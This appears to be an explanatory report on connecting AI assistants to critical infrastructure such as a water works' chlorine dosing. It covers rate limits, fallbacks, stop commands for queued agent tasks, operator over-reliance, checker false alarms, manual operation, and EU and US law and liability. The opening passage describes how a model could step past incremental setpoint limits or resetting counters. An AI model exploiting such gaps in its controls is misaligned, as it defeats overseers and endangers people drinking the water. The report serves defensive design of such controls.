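Suppose the barrier at the water works allows the setpoint to rise by at most 0.1 mg/L at a time, with ten minutes between changes. A model that makes the largest permitted change each time will raise the setpoint from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L in 15 steps, which takes less than two and a half hours. An hourly limit of 0.2 would extend this to about seven hours. A cumulative limit of 0.2 would stop the setpoint at 0.7, but if the counter resets every night, the model could reach 2.0 on the eighth day. It is safer to measure the total change from the last value a person approved.

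Setting a separate limit for each control can also allow a dangerous combination of settings. If one limit applies to the tank's inlet and another to its outlet, a model could fully open the inlet and shut the outlet without breaking either limit. The filter prevents this because its formula includes both flows. Engineers should limit the hazardous condition itself, in this case the water level, as well as each control.

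### When shutting down is dangerous

Closing the inlet prevents the tank from overflowing, but the tank then holds 38 m³ and loses 0.01 m³ per second, so it will be empty in 63 minutes. If a town or a fire service depends on that water, closing the inlet is only a temporary solution.

Sha and colleagues provided a separate safety controller for plants that are not "fail-safe", meaning that a failure could cause damage, to keep the process in a safe state, which is often a running state. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about aeroplanes, which can't stop in mid-air but can circle in a place known to be clear. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when its usual manoeuvre could do harm.

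At the water works, a sensible fallback would be the fixed program at 0.5 mg/L, with the separate safety system still ready to close the dosing line at 4.0 mg/L. Keeping the most recent setpoint works if the model's service goes down for an hour, but not if the model has just chosen a bad one, so the PLC also needs to store an approved setpoint. In a storm, the fixed program may give too little chlorine, and staff would have to take over.

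The owner also has to decide when the model gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. For the chlorine assistant, it may be better to wait until someone has found what triggered the fallback, because the same model given the same readings could well repeat the mistake.

### A stop order must reach the queued tasks

An agent can schedule work or pass it to another agent, so an operator who closes the assistant's window at midnight may not have cancelled the setpoint change it queued for 6 a.m. Tsipursky (2026) proposes a drill for this in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a message to a supplier, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently that the queued actions stopped,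 the agent's login no longer worked, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy, wrote this for broadband companies and reports no results from such a drill. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* applies the same idea to water companies.

Engineers can enforce a stop most dependably on the single path to the PLC, because every command has to pass through it, no matter which agent sent it or when it was queued. Tsipursky also suggests login credentials that expire when a maintenance window ends and delegated tasks that inherit the original limits. An integrator could add an expiry time to each command, so that a change meant for midnight can't take effect at dawn. Engineers can also require a person to approve each change beforehand, but a stop order must still block queued commands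 that the operator has already approved.

Stopping the assistant doesn't undo the changes it has made. If it raised the chlorine setpoint to 0.9 mg/L a minute before the stop, the PLC will keep dosing to 0.9. The stop procedure has to restore an approved setpoint and read it back to confirm it, and someone has to watch the chlorine analyser until the level in the pipe has also come down.

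## Can a person in the control room catch the model's mistakes?

A limit on the chlorine setpoint can block a request for 6.0 mg/L, but not a request for 1.2 mg/L that is wrong for that day's water. The usual solution is to have the control-room operator approve each change. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

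An approval step protects the plant only if the operator would refuse a bad change. To do that, the operator needs information from a source other than the model. If the assistant recommends a dose of 0.9 mg/L because a sensor reads low, and the screen shows only that sensor, the operator can do little more than repeat the model's reasoning. The operator also needs enough time to check the request and enough skill to know what a sensible dose would be.

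The last requirement is the authority to refuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that, in tests of AI use, people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, even when the AI confidently offers to make them. A night-shift operator may not know whether the job includes overruling software that head office bought. If any of the four requirements is missing, the plant's log will still record a human approval, even though the operator may have been unable to catch a mistake.

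### The tasks automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator keeps the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to be practice for them.

Suppose the operators at the water works used to decide on 20 dose changes a day, or 7,300 a year. If the assistant now proposes all of them and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the operators have to overrule it about seven times a year. With four crews sharing the shifts, each crew would overrule it fewer than two times a year on average, probably on days when water conditions are unusual.

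Watching for a rare error is also hard. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour if very little happens. Control rooms use alarms for this reason, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working.

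The problem may grow over time. Operators who ran a plant by hand before it was automated can draw on that experience, but their successors won't have it. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. CISA likewise warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails.

### Experiments with wrong advice

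*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people can make with an automated aid. They can follow its bad advice or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Most of the recent experiments concern the first kind.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that a person had produced the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts who thought it came from an AI gave revised marks that were 22% further from the objective mark than those of the experts who thought it came from a person. Only the label differed, so believing the score came from an AI made the experts correct the same mistake less fully.

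The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A control-room screen that lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would encourage the same mistake.

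AI advice can also make people overconfident. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which access to AI advice cut participants' accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying people for correct answers barely helped. In a plant, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer, because it leads the operator to call a technician.

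People can be persuaded by an AI's advice even when it is worthless. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which a robot sometimes disagreed with the participant. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong, but about two-thirds still let it change their minds.

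None of these experiments tested trained operators on equipment they knew, and some evidence suggests that such people do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where studies of that kind did find over-reliance, the evidence was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found over-reliance had recruited online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and have no stake in the result.

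An experienced operator with a stake in the town's water should be harder to mislead than an online worker, but an operator who has to clear a long queue of approvals is in a similar position. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with stronger over-reliance. An operator may therefore rely too much on the assistant during a storm, when the dose is harder to judge and the assistant is more likely to get it wrong.

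Control rooms are hard to study because few people are qualified to take part. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks, partly to develop a method for using novices as participants. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants worked through three control-room scenarios and then rated how far they trusted the AI's suggestions, how helpful the suggestions were and how much work they added. Such ratings are useful to designers, but they don't show whether an operator would reject a bad recommendation.

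### Why explanations often fail to help

Asking the model to explain its recommendations may not help an operator catch its mistakes. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, the people and the AI together were no more accurate than when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence.

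The way a screen displays a recommendation can influence people more than the explanation for it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study of nurses who used an AI system to judge how worried they should be about patients. The system showed its recommendation as a solid red bar, and the explanations beside it had very little influence on the nurses' concern.

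According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. At the water works, an operator can easily check the statement "the water has become twice as cloudy since 2 p.m." if the cloudiness readings are on the same screen. A fluent paragraph about chlorine chemistry is hard to check and may only make the recommendation sound more convincing. CISA encourages owners to explore tools that explain AI decisions but considers it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

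### Two hundred false alarms for nine real ones

An owner could add a checking program that flags suspicious recommendations, so the operator has to look closely only at those. Whether this works depends heavily on how rare the dangerous recommendations are.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 recommendations are dangerous. The checker flags 90% of the dangerous ones and only 2% of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
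|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are real is

9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4.3%

or about one in 23. At 20 recommendations a day, the operator would see a flag every two or three days but a real one only about every eight weeks. After 20 false alarms in a row, dismissing the next one without much thought is a natural response, and *Trusting the Tool* names false alarms as a frequent reason why people stop using an aid. If the operator came to dismiss half of the real flags, the checker and the operator together would stop between four and five of the ten dangerous changes instead of nine.

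Making the checker more sensitive would hardly raise the share of its flags that are correct. If it caught all ten dangerous recommendations, 4.8% of its flags would be correct. To make half of them correct, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 2% of harmless recommendations to about 0.09%.

The owner could also have software block every flagged change, so that nobody is tempted to approve one without checking it. This would block about 200 good changes in 500 days. That may be acceptable when the old setpoint is safe for a few more hours, but not when dirty water is arriving and needs more chlorine.

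Only one in 9,791 unflagged recommendations is dangerous, so the operator has good reason to trust them and will probably approve the dangerous one too.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

The time a person has to respond depends on the process, and no screen design can extend it.

| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | A short circuit on a power line | Investigate afterwards, because automatic protection has to act first |
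| Minutes | Chlorine rises after a bad setpoint change | Compare a few readings and reverse the change |
| Hours | Planned outages or pump schedules for the next day | Check other records, run a simulation, ask a colleague |

US transmission control centres process data from substations every few seconds, and their operators make decisions minute by minute, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). A fault that does its damage within a second may be over before the operator's screen has updated, so only automatic protection can deal with it.

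A person can help when there are minutes to respond, but small delays add up. Suppose chlorine will reach an unsafe level ten minutes after a wrong setpoint change. The operator takes three minutes to notice the rise, two to compare it with a second analyser, four to reach a technician by phone and one to enter the correction. That uses all ten minutes, and by then some over-chlorinated water is already in the pipe.

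The operator has limited time to catch a mistake once the assistant has acted, but if the assistant must wait for approval, the operator can take as long as the plant can safely stay as it is. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Letting a person veto a change afterwards therefore gives much less protection than requiring approval beforehand, even though companies may describe both as having a human in the loop.

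Approval is most promising when reviewers have hours to decide, as in CAISO's reviews of planned outages. But even then, pressure to save time can undermine it. Analysts' 40 hours of work on about 500 requests averages just under five minutes each. If reviewers instead spent 30 seconds on each AI recommendation, they would finish in a little over four hours. Much of the time saved would be time analysts used to spend examining the network independently. CAISO's reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation, which should make checking faster, but the owner of such a system needs to measure how many errors reviewers still catch.

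Requiring an operator's approval does little to protect the plant when requests arrive faster than anyone can examine them, when the operator sees only the model's own account, or when operators get in trouble only for refusing. The operator may still take the blame for an accident, as the safety driver of an Uber test car did after a fatal crash.

Approval records alone rarely show whether an operator is checking the model's recommendations. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful operator and one who approves everything will both have approval rates close to 100%. The infrastructure's owner can tell them apart by testing them in a simulator with a mix of good recommendations and known bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* stresses that such a test must also count how often people leave correct output alone, since someone who rejected everything would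 catch every error.

### What people can add

People know things about a plant that its instruments don't record. The technician who put the chlorine sensor in calibration fluid knows why it reads 0.2 mg/L, and the staff at Joo and Kim's test chamber know which dew-point sensor to ignore. Someone standing beside the dosing pump may smell chlorine or hear a worn bearing. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors, temperature sensors and their own senses.

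Human operators can catch trouble that software misses, though not reliably. In a 2026 SANS survey, operators noticed 20% of the reported cyber incidents in control systems, while dedicated detection tools found 38% (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*).

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. At the water works, the operator could enter a dose before seeing the assistant's. If the operator chose 0.55 mg/L and the assistant 0.9, the gap would be a reason to investigate. Entering a dose takes longer than clicking "approve", but it preserves some of the practice Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

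Warnings may also help. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that telling people about AI bias and error reduced the AI's influence on their decisions. A warning is easy to add, but the UC Merced participants were also warned, so it is a poor substitute for an independent reading.

That reading can also make the checker's flags more believable. Suppose a second check uses a separate chlorine analyser, has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 209 flags, it would confirm about eight of the nine real ones and four of the 200 false ones. Two-thirds of the confirmed flags would be real, so the control room could treat those as alarms and review the others less urgently. In practice the two checks will make some of the same mistakes, for instance when dirty water fouls both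 analysers, so the second check will help less than this example suggests.

The operator can also approve a large change in stages. If the assistant proposes raising the dose from 0.5 to 0.9 mg/L, the operator might allow 0.6, wait until the second analyser shows the expected rise, and then decide on the next step. This suits a process that changes slowly and can tolerate the old dose for a while. It would be too slow for a sudden contamination, which needs a response that staff have agreed on in advance.

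### Running the plant by hand

An operator who refuses the model's advice, or loses the model altogether, has to be able to run the process without it. The best recent evidence on how many plants could do this is a SANS (2026) survey, presented on 10 November, which covered a more demanding case. SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

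The survey question is about losing SCADA, which is worse than losing an AI assistant, since a waterworks whose assistant fails still has its PLCs and operator screens. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and several of the survey's sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The 40% are still a concern, because an owner who doesn't know whether staff can run the plant by hand can't count on them as a fallback.

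Other SANS surveys report more reassuring results, but they asked less demanding questions. In its survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems. In its 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had practised a plan for running manually or at reduced capacity during a cyber incident. A plant can pass a four-hour drill, or have a plan for reduced output, without being able to maintain safe production for two days.

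Senior managers are more optimistic than the practitioners. In a separate SANS survey of security executives, every respondent expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. The executives' incident exercises often leave out the people who would keep production going. Plant managers and frontline staff have to attend in only 58% of the programmes, while office IT security has to attend in 83%.

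Manual skill may also be limited to very few people. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. If those veterans learned the process before automation, as Bainbridge described, a written procedure may not replace their skill when they retire.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Practising without an AI assistant is much easier than practising without SCADA. The water works could switch the assistant off for one shift a week and have the operators choose the doses themselves, while the PLC's limits and the safety system stay active. With three shifts a day, each crew would make about seven dosing decisions a month instead of one or two corrections a year.

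## What must companies do before they connect a model?

Running one shift a week without the assistant would be sensible, but no general law requires it. The same is true of most safeguards described so far, from one-way links to limits on each setpoint. A company's legal duties depend on its industry, where its plant is and what it uses the model for. The official advice is much more specific than the law.

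### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on connecting AI systems to critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. According to the disclaimer, owners follow the guidance voluntarily. It does not change existing legal duties.

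CISA wants owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. In its worked example, a company that wants to predict generator failures with AI sets targets in advance: 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A water works that went through the same exercise might find that it needs only an ordinary controller that adjusts the dose to the flow. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarizes the advice in a press release as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

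CISA's warning against using language models for safety decisions appears in the guidance's table of risks. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible data. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the warning plainly covers the decision to close the dosing line at 4.0 mg/L. It is less clear whether the warning covers the everyday chlorine setpoint, because choosing that setpoint is not a safety function but can still create a hazard.

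The advice on contracts is the most practical part. CISA suggests that owners require their equipment vendors to:

- describe every AI feature in the product and say where its model runs
- warn the owner on discovering that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- accept limits on using the plant's data for training
- say whether the product can work without a constant internet connection
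- let the owner switch AI features off

The second of these is especially useful when the system is a language model, because a wrong dose in one town's water may reveal a fault that every copy of the model shares. But a small water company may have little power to negotiate with a large vendor, and voluntary guidance does not increase that power.

CISA also advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI controls, but lets owners choose the numbers. The water works might switch to its fixed dosing program if the PLC rejects three of the assistant's last 100 setpoints, or if the first and second chlorine analysers disagree for ten minutes. Staff should add these rules, and instructions for bypassing the assistant, to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

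The guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but it does not specify which humans. Owners are supposed to agree in advance with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator on who is responsible.

### When EU law treats a model as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding, but its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

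The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that deals only with aspects of convenience, automation or performance unrelated to safety does not qualify.

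The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how regulators might apply the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for a system to fall within it. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government must have designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software therefore falls outside this category at a waterworks that no government has designated.

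| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Traffic advice that doesn't trigger any change |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to monitor grid stability | Forecasting demand, with core safety functions handled separately |

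AI that works as a pressure sensor in a water system is also high-risk, but software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not, provided the existing safety systems still work independently. Most of the AI tools that power companies use, such as demand forecasting software, would probably not be high-risk either.

The chlorine assistant is harder to classify. Under European Union rules, a system counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, which depends on the provider's stated purpose, or if its malfunction would endanger health. If the supplier describes the assistant as a tool for saving chemicals, it may not meet the first test, but it could still meet the second. Even if the separate shut-off valve prevents an overdose, as the owner could argue, the assistant could still add too little chlorine and let untreated water reach the town.

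People can disagree even about what counts as a "malfunction". A model that raises the dose because it had no information about the calibration fluid is arguably working as designed.

The guidelines won't end such disputes. The Commission published the draft in May, before legislators adopted the new definition. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final version will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

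### What the provider and the deployer have to do

The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. At the water works, the integrator would usually be the provider of a finished assistant and the infrastructure owner the deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, and write technical documentation and instructions. It must design the system so that it keeps logs, allows human oversight, and is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Before the system enters service, the provider has to assess whether it meets these requirements. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider can normally do this assessment without an outside body.

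The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which covers two of the conditions an operator needs to refuse a bad dose. It must tell workers before using the system in their workplace. If the deployer believes the system has become dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

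Providers also have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and any "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report such a disruption within two days. The duty doesn't cover near misses, such as a dangerous setpoint that the PLC blocks.

A lighter duty already applies even if the assistant is not high-risk. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to help their staff understand AI. The Omnibus kept this duty but clarified that companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

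### How an owner can become the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act can move the provider's duties to a company that thought it was only a customer. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the water works subscribes to a general assistant for writing reports. An engineer later connects the assistant to the chlorine analysers and has it decide when to close the dosing line. The assistant's purpose is now to protect health. If the water works is a designated critical entity, it has made a high-risk system and become its provider. It would have to carry out the risk management, documentation and assessment described above for a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

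Under the Omnibus, the help the original provider must then give includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the water works with all of a provider's duties and no right to this help.

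Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus also made breaches of these rules on cooperation and agreements punishable by fines, generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The integrator should settle the agreement before connecting anything, because a developer who refuses to sign has shown that its model is unsuitable for the job.

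### When the European duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI (reworded in 2026) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for critical infrastructure (originally 2 August 2026) |
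| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for existing high-risk systems that public authorities use |

A system that enters service before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. This gives suppliers a reason to put their products into service before December 2027. It could also discourage improvements, since replacing the language model inside the assistant might count as a significant change. For a publicly owned water works, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest.

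### What changes for machines

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006 and covers equipment such as factory robots and many pumps. Manufacturers will have to protect control systems against foreseeable malicious interference and get an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether the assessment requirement covers a model that stopped learning before it entered service.

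Under this regulation, an owner or anyone else who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine also takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain additional protection. An integrator who lets a language model choose a robot's speed should therefore check whether the existing guards and safety controls are still sufficient. If the model can only request speeds within a range that the manufacturer has already assessed, the change may not be a substantial modification.

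Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2028. For about a year and a half, manufacturers will work under the new machinery rules without those AI requirements. Similarly, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules.

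### Grid, nuclear and aviation rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk category for infrastructure. Regulators apply their existing rules for each industry, most of which cover changes whether or not they involve AI.

**The grid.** NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The cybersecurity standards require companies to control remote access to important systems, and to authorise and document changes to those systems' software. A grid company that installed an agent in its control centre would have to meet these requirements, but the standards don't set a maximum error rate for a model's advice. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is not one of the mandatory standards.

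The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long allowed nuclear plant owners to make some changes without its approval, but only if the changes meet certain criteria, such as not increasing the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. An owner would struggle to show this for a language model whose failure rate is unknown. In practice, the rule keeps such models away from safety equipment, although it doesn't mention them. In 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations extensively, so the details may change.

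**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft systems before they fly. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing methods, not a set of certification rules. The roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that keep learning in service. It also warns that describing AI as if it were a person obscures the responsibility of the people who design and use it.

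Once owners have decided to use AI, CISA refers them to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The framework organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Because it applies to AI in any industry, plant engineers still have to work out what risk is acceptable for their own process. CISA notes a similar gap in international AI standards, which mostly concern office IT.

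### New York asks utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use at the state's gas, water and electric utilities. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must file reports twice a year, and the first were due within 60 days, by mid-November. They must explain how they use AI and whether each model is generative or more traditional machine learning. The regulators' concerns include privacy and fabricated answers.

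This duty requires a utility to report a model but not to get permission first, so the utility can connect the model and describe it afterwards. The filings could still provide a regular count of the systems in use, which is missing almost everywhere else. To be useful for safety, the count would have to separate models that only give advice from those that can change a setpoint. The distinction between generative and traditional AI doesn't show this, since a traditional model can control a valve and a chatbot may only search manuals.

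The commission also has an older proceeding on utilities' cybersecurity. Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure* describes the draft regulations the commission proposed in June 2025.

### What the frontier laws leave to the plant

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison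 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

These laws deal with catastrophes. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping someone make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. A chlorine overdose that sent 15 people for treatment would fall well below that threshold. Even a much larger overdose might not qualify if a misread sensor caused it.

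A developer can therefore meet all its duties under these laws even if its model is unfit to dose water. The laws don't require it to test the model on a particular plant, or specify which account the water works should give the assistant, what range to allow or who must approve a change. The developer's published framework can help a buyer compare suppliers, but the owner and the integrator still have to show that the connection is safe.

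### Stricter rules or existing safety law?

Supporters of existing safety law can point out that most of it regulates results, whatever technology produces them. US drinking-water rules, for example, limit chlorine to 4 mg/L as a yearly average, whether an operator, a PLC or a language model chooses the dose. Engineers can also meet functional safety rules by certifying a simple barrier around the model. If a law required proof that the model itself was reliable, current testing could rarely provide it.

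The EU's experience supports some of this. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and it acknowledged that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. It also moved machinery out of most of the Act to avoid overlapping rules. A broad high-risk category could require the same paperwork for a demand-forecasting system as for an emergency shut-off system, but the law firm William Fry reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the category broadly.

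The argument for stricter rules starts with the gaps in that older law. A yearly average can hide a dangerous overdose that lasts one afternoon, and people may have drunk the water by the time a sample reveals it. The EU regulation that eased the timetable also lists risks that the AI Act is meant to address alongside product law, including unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and a lack of transparency. The exemption for undesignated companies is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because the same error can poison people in a small town as well as in a city. Small companies are also the least likely to have the staff to follow 25 pages of voluntary advice.

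Postponing the duties until standards exist also has a drawback, because companies can connect models in the meantime. But bringing the date forward would not create the missing test methods. The case for new duties is stronger when they require companies to share information. A water works can build its own barrier under existing law, but it can't find out on its own that the supplier has changed the model or that the same assistant has proposed a dangerous dose in another town. Legislators could require suppliers to announce model changes and owners to report blocked commands. Any plant that sends its commands through a single checked path, as Joo and Kim's does, already has a log of blocked commands.

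## Who pays when the connected system causes harm?

An unannounced model change can cause an accident and make it hard to work out who owes compensation. A hypothetical accident at the waterworks shows how the law divides liability.

Suppose an integrator builds the chlorine assistant on a developer's language model and sells it under its own name. To run a test during installation, the integrator turns off the PLC's upper limit of 2.0 mg/L and the separate shut-off at 4.0 mg/L. Nobody turns them back on. Months later, the developer replaces the model with a new version. An operator asks for 0.6 mg/L, but the new version gets the scale wrong and sends 60. The pump runs at full speed, and heavily chlorinated water reaches the town.

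Two hundred residents fall ill. Their losses average 50,000 dollars or euros each, for a total of 10 million. A family's aquarium fish die, a workshop loses a batch of dyed cloth, and a café closes for two days.

### What residents must prove in the United States

Most US injury claims fall under state law, so the details vary by state. A resident would usually sue for negligence and have to show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the illness. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts judge whether a company took reasonable care by weighing the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Turning a limit back on takes minutes, so the integrator would struggle to defend leaving it off.

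The claim against the developer is harder to prove. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have had trouble defining the standard of care for software development. Anyone can say what a careful integrator would have done after the test, but residents would need expert witnesses to establish how many dosing commands, if any, a careful developer would try before releasing a general-purpose model.

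Several companies can cause the same injury. The overdose would not have happened without the new model version, and either protection would have prevented it, so neither the integrator nor the developer can escape liability by blaming the other.

A company may also argue that it could not have foreseen such an odd mistake. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees a difficulty here because AI systems can act in ways that neither developers nor deployers fully foresee. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. They treat a model's known unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. Their argument seems better for a chlorine pump, since an overdose is the first hazard an engineer would list.

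Written rules can help prove negligence. According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts often treat a breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and give considerable weight to industry standards and best practices. One afternoon of excess chlorine might not breach the yearly US limit, but a resident's lawyer could present CISA's voluntary guidance as best practice.

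| Company | What a resident would try to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure owner | It accepted the system without checking that the limits were on | It relied on the integrator's expertise |
| Integrator | It left the protections off, or sold a defective assistant | The owner approved the installation, and the model made the error |
| Equipment vendor | The PLC was defective, or the vendor helped to design the connection | The PLC's limit worked until someone turned it off |
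| Developer | It released the update carelessly, or the model was defective | It sold a general-purpose model and didn't design the dosing system |

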